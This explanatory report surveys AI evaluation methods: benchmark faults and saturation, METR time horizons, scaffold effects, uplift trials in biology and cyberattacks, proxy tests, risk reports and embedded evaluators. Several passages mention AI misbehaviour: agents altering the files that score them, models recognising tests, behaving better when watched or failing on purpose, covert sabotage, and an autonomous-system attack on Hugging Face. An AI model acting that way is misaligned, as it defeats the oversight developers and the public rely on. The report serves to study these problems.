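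The faults mattered so much, even after developers had checked every problem, because faults in a benchmark become more important as models improve. Suppose 5% of the problems have tests that reject correct solutions, so models always fail them. When the best model fails 67% of all problems, the faulty ones make up about 7% of its failures, and hardly anyone notices. When it fails only 20%, they make up a quarter.

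Leaked problems make this worse. The problems came from public websites, which made them realistic but difficult to keep out of training data. If a test accepts only one particular solution, a model that remembers the original programmer's fix will pass, while a more capable model that writes a different correct fix will fail. Near the top of the scale, a higher score might therefore mean only that a model remembers more.

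Passing the tests also doesn't mean the work is good enough to use. METR reported in a March 2026 note that many solutions that pass SWE-bench's tests would not be merged into the projects they were written for.

Kwa and colleagues had applied their own method to SWE-bench Verified in 2025. For models from 2024, the horizon doubled about every 70 days on that benchmark, against 104 days on METR's tasks. They attribute at least part of the difference to SWE-bench's human times, which are annotators' estimates and were too low for the easiest problems. This made the horizons of weak models look too short, and so made progress look too fast.

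### One model, several scores

Elicitation matters more in an agentic test than in a question set because the test setup can hold a model back in more ways. The scaffold may present tools in a way the model handles badly, discard information the model needs later, or stop the model before it has finished. Kwa and colleagues had to give o1 and o1-preview a slightly different scaffold from the other models because both struggled to use tools and respond to feedback.

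The researchers call their results a reasonable lower bound. They spent two to three engineer-weeks on elicitation for each of two models and made at most minor changes for the others. They also used little computation. More than 80% of the successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged for the same task, so they could have paid for many more attempts to improve the results and still spent less than the expert would have cost. METR now checks after each evaluation whether the model had enough tokens.

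When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, it also changed the software that runs the tests, and this gave it a chance to measure how much the set-up matters. It had used its own system, Vivaria, since 2023. It moved to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute. In Inspect, an evaluator defines a set of tasks, a "solver" (which can be a full agent with tools) and a scorer, and the framework runs them and records what happened. METR ran five models on the original tasks in both systems, and their 50% horizons, in minutes, were:

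| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

Much of this variation is noise. METR also compared each model's success rate task by task, a more sensitive test, and found significant differences only for GPT-4o and o3. Both did better in Vivaria, and METR concludes that they were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts. On the enlarged suite, the gaps nearly disappeared for the three models that METR tested in both systems (o3 scored 116 and 119 minutes). Switching between competent general-purpose scaffolds therefore seems to matter, but less than changing the tasks.

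A scaffold adapted to a particular model can matter much more, as the ARC-AGI tests show. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs them, designs puzzles that are manageable for people but hard for models. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one into the other. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on it in May 2025, as Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). Eighteen months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small interactive environments without instructions, so the solver has to explore to discover the goal. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve all the environments, while frontier models scored below 1%.

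In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 using a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard set-up. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes both results from ARC Prize, and elsewhere gives a score of 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard set-up. Fable 5.2 therefore appears better at this kind of problem when only the standard results are compared, but Astra ranks first when each model's best known result is used.

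The right set-up depends on the purpose of the test. A buyer who plans to put different models into the same software needs the standard set-up, because it shows how each would perform there. A safety team trying to rule out a dangerous ability needs the adapted set-up, because an attacker can adapt the scaffold too. If ARC-AGI-3 measured a dangerous ability, a reported score of 70.3% would have badly understated it.

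### Do time horizons mislead about real work?

Screenshots of METR's graph circulate widely among engineers and businesspeople. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the people who post them often imply that AI will soon replace much of the world's office work. METR rejects that reading. It describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer who knows little about the project could do in two hours. Nearly all the tasks in its suite involve software, machine learning or security, and it expects horizons in other fields to differ by several orders of magnitude.

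The formula behind METR's graph assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption. They replaced log t in the formula with a flexible curve, f(log t), whose slope can vary, and fitted it to METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means that longer tasks in that range are hardly more difficult for models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their version also predicts results on held-out tasks better than METR's.

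This affects the early part of the graph more than the recent part. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, and some of the apparent progress in the models that followed it was on the flat part of the curve. The newest models have horizons far above 30 minutes, where the curve is close to the straight line METR assumed. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

The human times are another weak point, since 29% of the tasks have no valid measurement. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, reworked METR's analysis to include the uncertainty in these times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less certain. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between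 two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger experts, but this possible bias remains untested.

The objection that matters most in practice comes from data on work inside AI companies. OpenAI and Google have published results for their models on tasks from their own staff. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these with horizons estimated for the same models from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes a smaller trial in which Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its staff's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its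 index of AI capabilities.

Naam's ratios need some care because the longer horizons are derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than from METR's measurements. Any error in the conversion affects the ratio. But METR's own work also gives reason to expect a large gap. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a few real problems in METR's code as the staff who maintained it. Models performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. If OpenAI's staff judge the length of a task by their own speed, this difference could explain much, but not all, of a 33-fold gap.

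Real work is also messier than test tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as a new situation, a limited resource or a need to coordinate with others in real time. Each additional feature lowered the success rate by roughly 8%. The average task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than 8, while writing a good research paper would involve 9 to 15.

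METR's main defence is that the trend matters more than the level. In the 2025 study, success rates on tasks shorter than an hour rose by 40 percentage points for both messier and cleaner tasks. If real work follows the same trend from a lower starting point, the graph has the right slope, but real work lags it by some months. With a doubling time of four months, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a lag of about 20 months.

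Naam also disputes the slope. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend would imply. If that continues, METR's defence fails, because the horizon on real work would fall further behind the graph every month. Four months of data from one company is not enough to settle this, and METR's comparison does not cover the messiest work, because its suite included none. The judgement tasks in the November update are a first attempt to fill that gap.

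### What a test protocol now has to specify

In 2022, HELM could describe its test conditions briefly by listing the questions, the prompt with its five solved examples, and the scoring rule. Another laboratory could use that description to repeat the test and expect a similar score. For an agentic test, a description limited to those three items would leave out most of the choices that determine the result.

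The protocol has to specify the scaffold, including its version, tools and prompts, and the limits on tokens and time. It should give the number of runs per task and how the evaluator combined the results, since a model that succeeds once in six runs is much less reliable than one that succeeds every time. It also has to record how much effort went into elicitation and whether the evaluator used separate tasks for it.

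A rule for scoring cheating is just as necessary, and the evaluator should set it before seeing the results. An agent with a computer terminal may be able to alter the files that decide its score, whereas a model answering multiple-choice questions has few ways to cheat during the test. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of rule changed the measured time horizon by a factor of more than 20, a larger difference than that between most pairs of competing models.

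To interpret a time horizon, a reader also has to know who the human experts were, how well they knew the project, what share of the task lengths are estimates, and which version of the suite the evaluator used. The success rate matters too, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 59 minutes at 50% but only a quarter of that at 80%.

The protocol should specify whether the test aims to compare models under equal conditions or to find the most that one model can do. HELM had only the first aim, and identical prompts suited it. An evaluator with the second aim has to choose a different set-up for each model and change it when a better one appears. The protocol therefore can't prescribe one scaffold, but it can require the evaluator to report which scaffolds they tried, how they chose between them, and when they ran the test.

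## What do trials with human participants measure, and how quickly do their results date?

A time horizon describes what a model can do by itself. Many of the dangers that worry governments involve a person working with a model, such as someone without scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon. How much the model helps depends on what that person could have done with a search engine, whether they ask the right questions, and whether they notice wrong answers. A benchmark score doesn't measure any of these factors. A model could score 90% on a virology exam and still be no help, either because the answers are easy to find online or because the hard part is manual work.

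### How an uplift trial works

Researchers randomly assign people to the AI group or the internet-only group, as in a medical trial. Apart from chance differences, the groups are then alike in ability and motivation, so if one group does much better, the models are the most likely reason. The internet-only group shows what people can already do without AI.

The researchers also choose an endpoint, the result that will count as success, before they see any data. Otherwise they could measure twenty things and report only the best result. Careful teams register the choice publicly in advance.

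Uplift compares the share of people who succeed with AI, p₁, with the share who succeed without it, p₀, either as a difference, p₁ − p₀, or as a ratio, p₁/p₀. Both measures are useful because a rise from 2% to 6% and a rise from 30% to 90% each triple the success rate, but the first adds four successful people per hundred and the second adds sixty. AI can also make people do worse, which is one reason *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term.

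In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of running trials with human participants. The 16 trials discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. The researchers running three of the trials did not expect to publish them, for security or commercial reasons.

### Early trials on paper

RAND, an American policy research institute, and OpenAI both published trials on biological threats in January 2024. RAND's participants planned a biological attack on paper, and the plans made with a language model were not significantly better than those made without one. The models had their ordinary safeguards and often refused to help, so the trial may have understated what they could do.

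OpenAI tested a version of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards in a trial with 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Access to the model raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

Anthropic reported the first uplift trial with obvious consequences alongside Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Novices tried to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and the model gave them notable help. According to Zhang, Knight and colleagues (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026), this result contributed to Anthropic's decision to give the model a stricter safety designation, AI Safety Level 3. They also point out that some earlier uplift studies had only 8 to 10 participants. In a group that small, one unusually able person can change the average a lot.

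### Active Site's laboratory trial

A good written plan does not guarantee a successful experiment, so Active Site, a research non-profit, ran a trial in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. They attempted five tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials. Staff gave them safety training and told them the goals, but not how to achieve those goals.

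Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet-only group. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' usual safety filters. Firewalls blocked AI tools for the internet-only group, including AI summaries in search results. The scientists who judged the work did not know which group it came from.

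Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet-only group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the trial's endpoint. The P value was 0.759, meaning that if the models made no difference, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about 76% of the time. This result therefore gives no reason to think that the models helped.

But the result is also weak evidence that the models did not help, because so few people finished. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, its success rate would have been 7.8%, and the models would have looked slightly useful. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, while specialists and experienced forecasters expected 27% and 12%. Given the control group's success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval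 for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

The intermediate results look better for the models. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was 69% against 55%, on a core task that requires keeping cells alive, and narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and 21 of those steps were completed by more people in the AI group than in the other group. Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17 instead. The team also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight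 than the endpoint.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), an earlier and smaller study, concludes that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift trials. It favours a rich description of how people use the models, partly because regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Active Site's trial supports the case for description, since its step-by-step records were more informative than its endpoint. It is harder to accept that trials need not give a yes-or-no answer, because Anthropic had already used one to help decide which safeguards a model needed, and such a decision requires judging whether the effect is large.

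### Why tasks on a computer gave a much larger effect

On 26 February 2026, eight days after the date on Active Site's paper, the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio published a study with a very different result. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, drawn from eight collections including Humanity's Last Exam. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four collections with expert results, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and might have done better with more time.

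The design was looser than Active Site's. Ten of the novices did the written and multiple-choice tasks, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 typically each did one programming task under a single condition. The looser design alone is unlikely to explain an effect this large. Different models cannot explain it either, because both trials offered o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

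The kind of work most likely explains the difference. On a computer-based problem, the model can produce the whole answer, and the novice only has to pass it on. Models working alone often did better than novices with models, so some novices must have ignored good answers or made them worse. In a laboratory, the novice has to carry out the advice by hand. Both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than from text.

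Planning errors also contributed to the failures, alongside limited manual skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one core task, which includes a planning step that can be done entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people as getting this step right. Only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed, so manual work looked like the main obstacle. According to the notebooks, however, many of the 56 had requested the right materials along with wrong ones and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded.

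That figure may overstate the group's manual skills, since the people who planned well may also have been more careful workers. But it shows that bad plans, many based on the models' bad advice, caused much of the failure. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and give better answers to poorly written questions. Repeating the trial with newer models could therefore show a larger effect, even if novices' manual skills are no better.

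### Are novices the right people to study?

Some biosecurity specialists think trials should concentrate on people who already know some biology. Trained people can ask precise questions and recognise wrong answers, so they should benefit from a better model sooner than novices do. If companies wait for a trial to show that novices can succeed, more experienced people may already have had dangerous help for some time. Two past cases give this argument some support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo put people with graduate degrees in charge of its biological weapons programme, and investigators concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 probably came from a senior American biodefence researcher.

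The argument for studying novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million would kill on a huge scale if they could. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 biologists with PhDs. Even a small chance of success for each novice could then matter more than a large chance for each expert. The calculation assumes that biologists are as likely as anyone else to want to kill on that scale, and it leaves out how much more damage an expert might do.

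Evidence on whether experts or novices gain more from AI is thin and mixed. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, the biologists gained more than the students. A cybersecurity trial that RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute suggests the opposite (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). In that trial, 157 people attempted simulated attacks, half of them with AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for participants with technical skills. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI, and the differences were generally not statistically significant.

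Trials with experts are also harder to run because experts vary more than novices. Two experts may differ by twenty years of practice, so random groups have to be larger before they balance. One solution is a crossover design, in which each expert does one task with AI and a similar task without it. Half of them start with AI, and researchers compare each person only with themselves. Anthropic has tested biologists with PhDs on written plans. In the results it reported with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, those with models scored 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, though even the best plans were not fully workable. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial of experts doing laboratory work.

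### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR measured ordinary productivity in a randomized trial from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source programmers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), which surprised many people, including some of the programmers. One programmer wrote a few months later, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, that a slowdown was plausible for the models of early 2025 but much harder to believe for those released since.

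METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. AI now seemed to save the returning programmers 18% of their time, although the interval runs from a saving of 38% to a loss of 9%. The estimated saving for the new recruits was 4%, with a similarly inconclusive interval.

Becker, Rush and colleagues explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) why METR did not trust these numbers. More programmers were refusing to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made these problems worse.

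Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. The average saving is 25%. If the programmer holds back three of the tasks AI helps with, the trial includes only seven, and the measured saving drops to 14%. This bias grows as models improve, because the better AI gets at a task, the less willing people are to risk having to do it by hand.

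The measurements also had problems. Some programmers ran several AI agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, so they could not easily say how long a task had taken. One programmer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR still thinks its programmers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it treats the trial as very weak evidence of how much faster.

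The design depended on people being willing to work under either condition, and within a year many programmers no longer were. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from the end of November, tried to avoid this problem by giving everyone AI and the same task, making a program for training models run faster. Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

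In a trial that compares two AI models, no participant has to work without AI, and none can hold back a task. But the result shows only how much more one model helps than the other, not how much either helps compared with no AI. Researchers could link a series of these trials by multiplying the ratios, but the errors would compound.

Biological trials still have a workable control group, because most people can learn laboratory techniques without AI, but it is getting harder to maintain. Active Site blocked AI summaries in search results but had to rely on participants not using AI at home, and four of the 76 in the internet-only group admitted that they occasionally had.

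### How old a result is when it appears

Active Site's paper is dated 180 days after the trial ended and 237 days after it began. In those 180 days, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released at least six frontier models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. All three companies had therefore replaced their best models from the trial before the paper came out.

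The models also changed during the trial. The AI group got GPT-5 for the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five, so the help available in August differed slightly from that in June. In a drug trial, the drug normally stays the same. Paskov and colleagues classify this as a problem with little or no precedent in other fields, and the people they interviewed suggested using fixed, numbered versions of a model. This makes a trial easier to interpret, but participants go without the newest model.

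Other trials have appeared sooner after their data collection ended:

| Trial | Data collection | Published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, programming | February to June 2025 | July 2025 | about 1 month |
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory biology | June to August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 months |
| Aguirre and colleagues, cyberattacks | September 2025 to January 2026 | May 2026 | about 4 months |

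Faster publication only partly keeps results from dating. METR published its slowdown result almost immediately, but within about seven months it believed the result no longer described how programmers worked. The newest models in the cybersecurity trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were more than nine months old when the results came out, and running the trial had taken most of that time.

Luca Righetti, a senior author on Active Site's trial, writes in a post for METR that a company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too little time for a trial of this kind. He therefore proposes a trial about every six months, with quicker benchmark tests for each new model in between. The trials would show how far the benchmark scores can be trusted as a guide to what people can do.

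If every trial took as long to publish as Active Site's, the latest published result under this scheme would always describe models from six to twelve months earlier. Righetti accepts some delay where a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after release. The proposal does not work if anyone can download the model, because the company can't take it back, or if a few months of extra risk would be intolerable. For the same reason, Righetti wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they need them.

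Money is less of an obstacle to these trials than it might seem. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a well-known set of biology questions. Another question set, the Virology Capabilities Test, cost an estimated $0.4 million. Adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are there. Skilled staff are scarcer than money, and Active Site's trial needed four people working full-time for more than a year.

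Righetti also warns against treating a trial as conclusive evidence of how dangerous a model is. A trial measures the model together with its users' skill, and many of Active Site's participants were beginners with AI too. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. Outside developers may also need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. Both factors would make a trial's estimate of the eventual risk too low. On the other hand, Active Site's participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would.

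The method of comparing people with and without a model has lasted much better than its results. RAND and OpenAI used it in January 2024, and researchers were still using it two years later, by which time the best scores on GPQA Diamond had risen from below 40% to above 90%. Active Site's endpoint is also far from saturated, since only about 5% of participants with AI reached it. The trial makes the next one easier to plan, because researchers now know roughly how many novices succeed without AI. Righetti gives a rise of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would matter for policy. By the usual formula, a trial would need roughly 90 to 110 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting such a rise from a baseline of 6.6%, which is not many more than Active Site had. It would need new participants, because the original 153 are no longer novices, and the new ones would probably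 have more practice using AI.

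## What did evaluators turn to when fixed tests could no longer rule out dangerous abilities?

Developers can rarely test directly for the abilities that worry them most. A company can't let a model attack a real power grid to find out whether it could, and checking whether a model can replace a research team might take months. Developers therefore use an easier proxy task that any model with the dangerous ability should also manage. If the model fails it, they conclude that the model lacks the dangerous ability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all used this reasoning in their safety cases, the written arguments that a model is safe enough to use or release.

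The argument has two premises: any model that can do the dangerous thing can do the proxy, and this model can't do the proxy. If both are true, the model can't do the dangerous thing. When a model passes the proxy test, the argument no longer works, but this doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, because many models that can do the proxy can't do the dangerous thing.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has the dangerous ability. A model with the ability would pass the proxy test 95% of the time, and a model without it 10% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to about 1.4%. A year later, models have improved so much that even those without the ability pass 95% of the time, so the developer's estimate stays at 20% whatever the result.

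Failing an easy proxy test is convincing evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but models soon pass such tests. Harder proxy tests stay useful for longer, but failing one is weaker evidence because a dangerous model might fail it too.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and a survey of 16 people

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, which would have called for stricter safeguards under AI Safety Level 4. Earlier models had failed enough tests to rule this out, but Opus 4.6 passed most of them. In one test of how much a model can speed up a program, it reached a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental scaffold. The threshold was 100-fold, and Anthropic associated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work.

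Anthropic accepted in its *System Card* (2026) for the model, quoted in the newsletter *The Memo* (2026), that most of its automated tests "no longer provide useful evidence" for ruling out that level. Its decision then rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). They judged that the model could not do the job. Staff also estimated that it made them 30% to 700% more productive, with a median of 100%.

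In its original review, published in May, METR (2026) found that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". A larger sample would reduce random error but not any bias the staff share, such as a wish to see their employer's model released. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that a model could speed up AI research to a dangerous degree well before it could replace a researcher.

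METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but by then it had its own test results, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any key field of research. Much of this reassuring evidence came after the release, so if the model had been dangerous, people might have found out through an accident.

Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, also accepted the decision to release the model but thought the system for making such decisions had broken down. He added that other companies' systems were worse.

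### What harder tests would cost

The obvious remedy is to write harder tests. A METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity in early 2026, estimated that fifty new 32-hour tasks, each attempted by two people, would take over 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

METR's figures make this plausible. At the hourly rate it uses for engineers, 3,200 hours cost about $460,000. If roughly half of the attempts fail, as in its 2025 study, and failed attempts take as long as successful ones, two successes per task would require about 6,200 hours and cost nearly $900,000, excluding the cost of writing the tasks.

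A large AI company can afford that. The longer-lasting problem is time, because models keep improving while people write and attempt the tasks, so a benchmark may be saturated before it is finished. The researcher predicted that, if progress continued at the same rate, by mid-2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier would rule out dangerous abilities in a frontier model. This is a strong claim and one person's forecast, but it looks less extreme given that METR warned readers about its longest measurements 99 days after releasing its enlarged suite.

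Unsolved problems in mathematics would save evaluators some work, since nobody has to write an answer key. Evaluators can give the same problem to several models at once, but they can't safely reuse it for next year's models, which may have seen a published solution in training. Uplift trials don't solve the problem either, since they take months.

### Models that recognise a test

Harder tests would deal with saturation but not with evaluation awareness, which undermines the assumption that a model behaves in a test as it does in ordinary use. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. It disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An evaluator who only searched the model's replies for remarks about being tested would therefore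 have missed most cases.

In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a newer model, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. This figure and the earlier 80% do not form a trend, because a model can consider a possibility without reaching the right conclusion. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examine separately whether models can distinguish tests from real use and whether they tend to. An identification rate should also be reported with a false-alarm rate, because a model that took everything for a test would identify every evaluation correctly.

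A model's awareness of being tested matters because it changes the model's behaviour. In a talk, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, described experiments on this effect. The model did more covert harm when researchers suppressed its awareness and less when they increased it (Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*).

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations but only 1% of situations it takes for a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, the evaluator measures a rate of 2.8%. If a later version recognises 95% of them, the measured rate falls to about 1.5%. The model seems to have improved, although its behaviour in real use is the same.

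Failing a test is also weaker evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability if the model can recognise the test, because it could fail on purpose.

### Surveys, data on real use and written risk reports

Anthropic's survey had obvious flaws, but in May 2026 METR (2026) still called surveys a useful, if flawed, complement to other evidence. They are cheap and can address questions that researchers could hardly study otherwise, though people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities. Data from real use cover far more people and tasks than any test, and there is no test for the model to detect. But people choose which tasks to give to AI, so it is hard to work out what would have happened without it.

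Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's projects as in 2024. The company said this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

In July, METR (2026) tried to estimate what an eightfold increase in code implied for research as a whole. In its simplest model, a researcher's output rises by a factor of M^β, where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If M = 8 and β = 0.5, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If half of it were padding, M would be 4 and output would only double. If researchers had spent only 30% of their time coding, an eightfold increase in code would raise output by a factor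 of about 1.9. The calculation supports a substantial speed-up, but its size depends on numbers that outsiders can't check.

Companies have begun to combine different kinds of evidence in written risk reports. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic described the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible", and METR reviewed the report that October (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). A risk report can include arguments that a benchmark can't support. For example, a company might accept that a model could do serious damage but argue that the model shows no inclination to, or that monitoring would catch it.

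The conclusions are harder to compare than scores. In April 2026 Anthropic rated the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low", but higher than for its earlier models. METR had accepted the same rating for the risk that Opus 4.6 would automate research. Someone who read only the ratings would not know that Anthropic thought the risk had risen.

Readers of the public versions also miss some of the argument. The public version of Anthropic's August report describes a significant speed-up from AI, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, which METR could read, the central estimate was just below two and Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

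That difference could affect a decision. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. On 15 October the company announced that it had begun with METR. Six METR staff now have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety,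 because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that external evaluators need to work inside AI companies. They had usually tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. By then the company may have been using the model internally for months, and it could do damage during that time too. Apollo's example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack arose much earlier in development than any test of a finished model. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator at the time, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but its argument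 about timing doesn't depend on that interest.

Embedded assessors can also partly address evaluation awareness. They can read records of what a model did while employees used it for ordinary work, and sometimes its raw written reasoning. The model may still suspect that it is being tested, but the assessors no longer have to build a test that looks real.

On 16 November OpenAI announced four assessors of its own in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks differ a good deal, as the company's descriptions in Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, show:

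| Assessor | What it examines | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the run |
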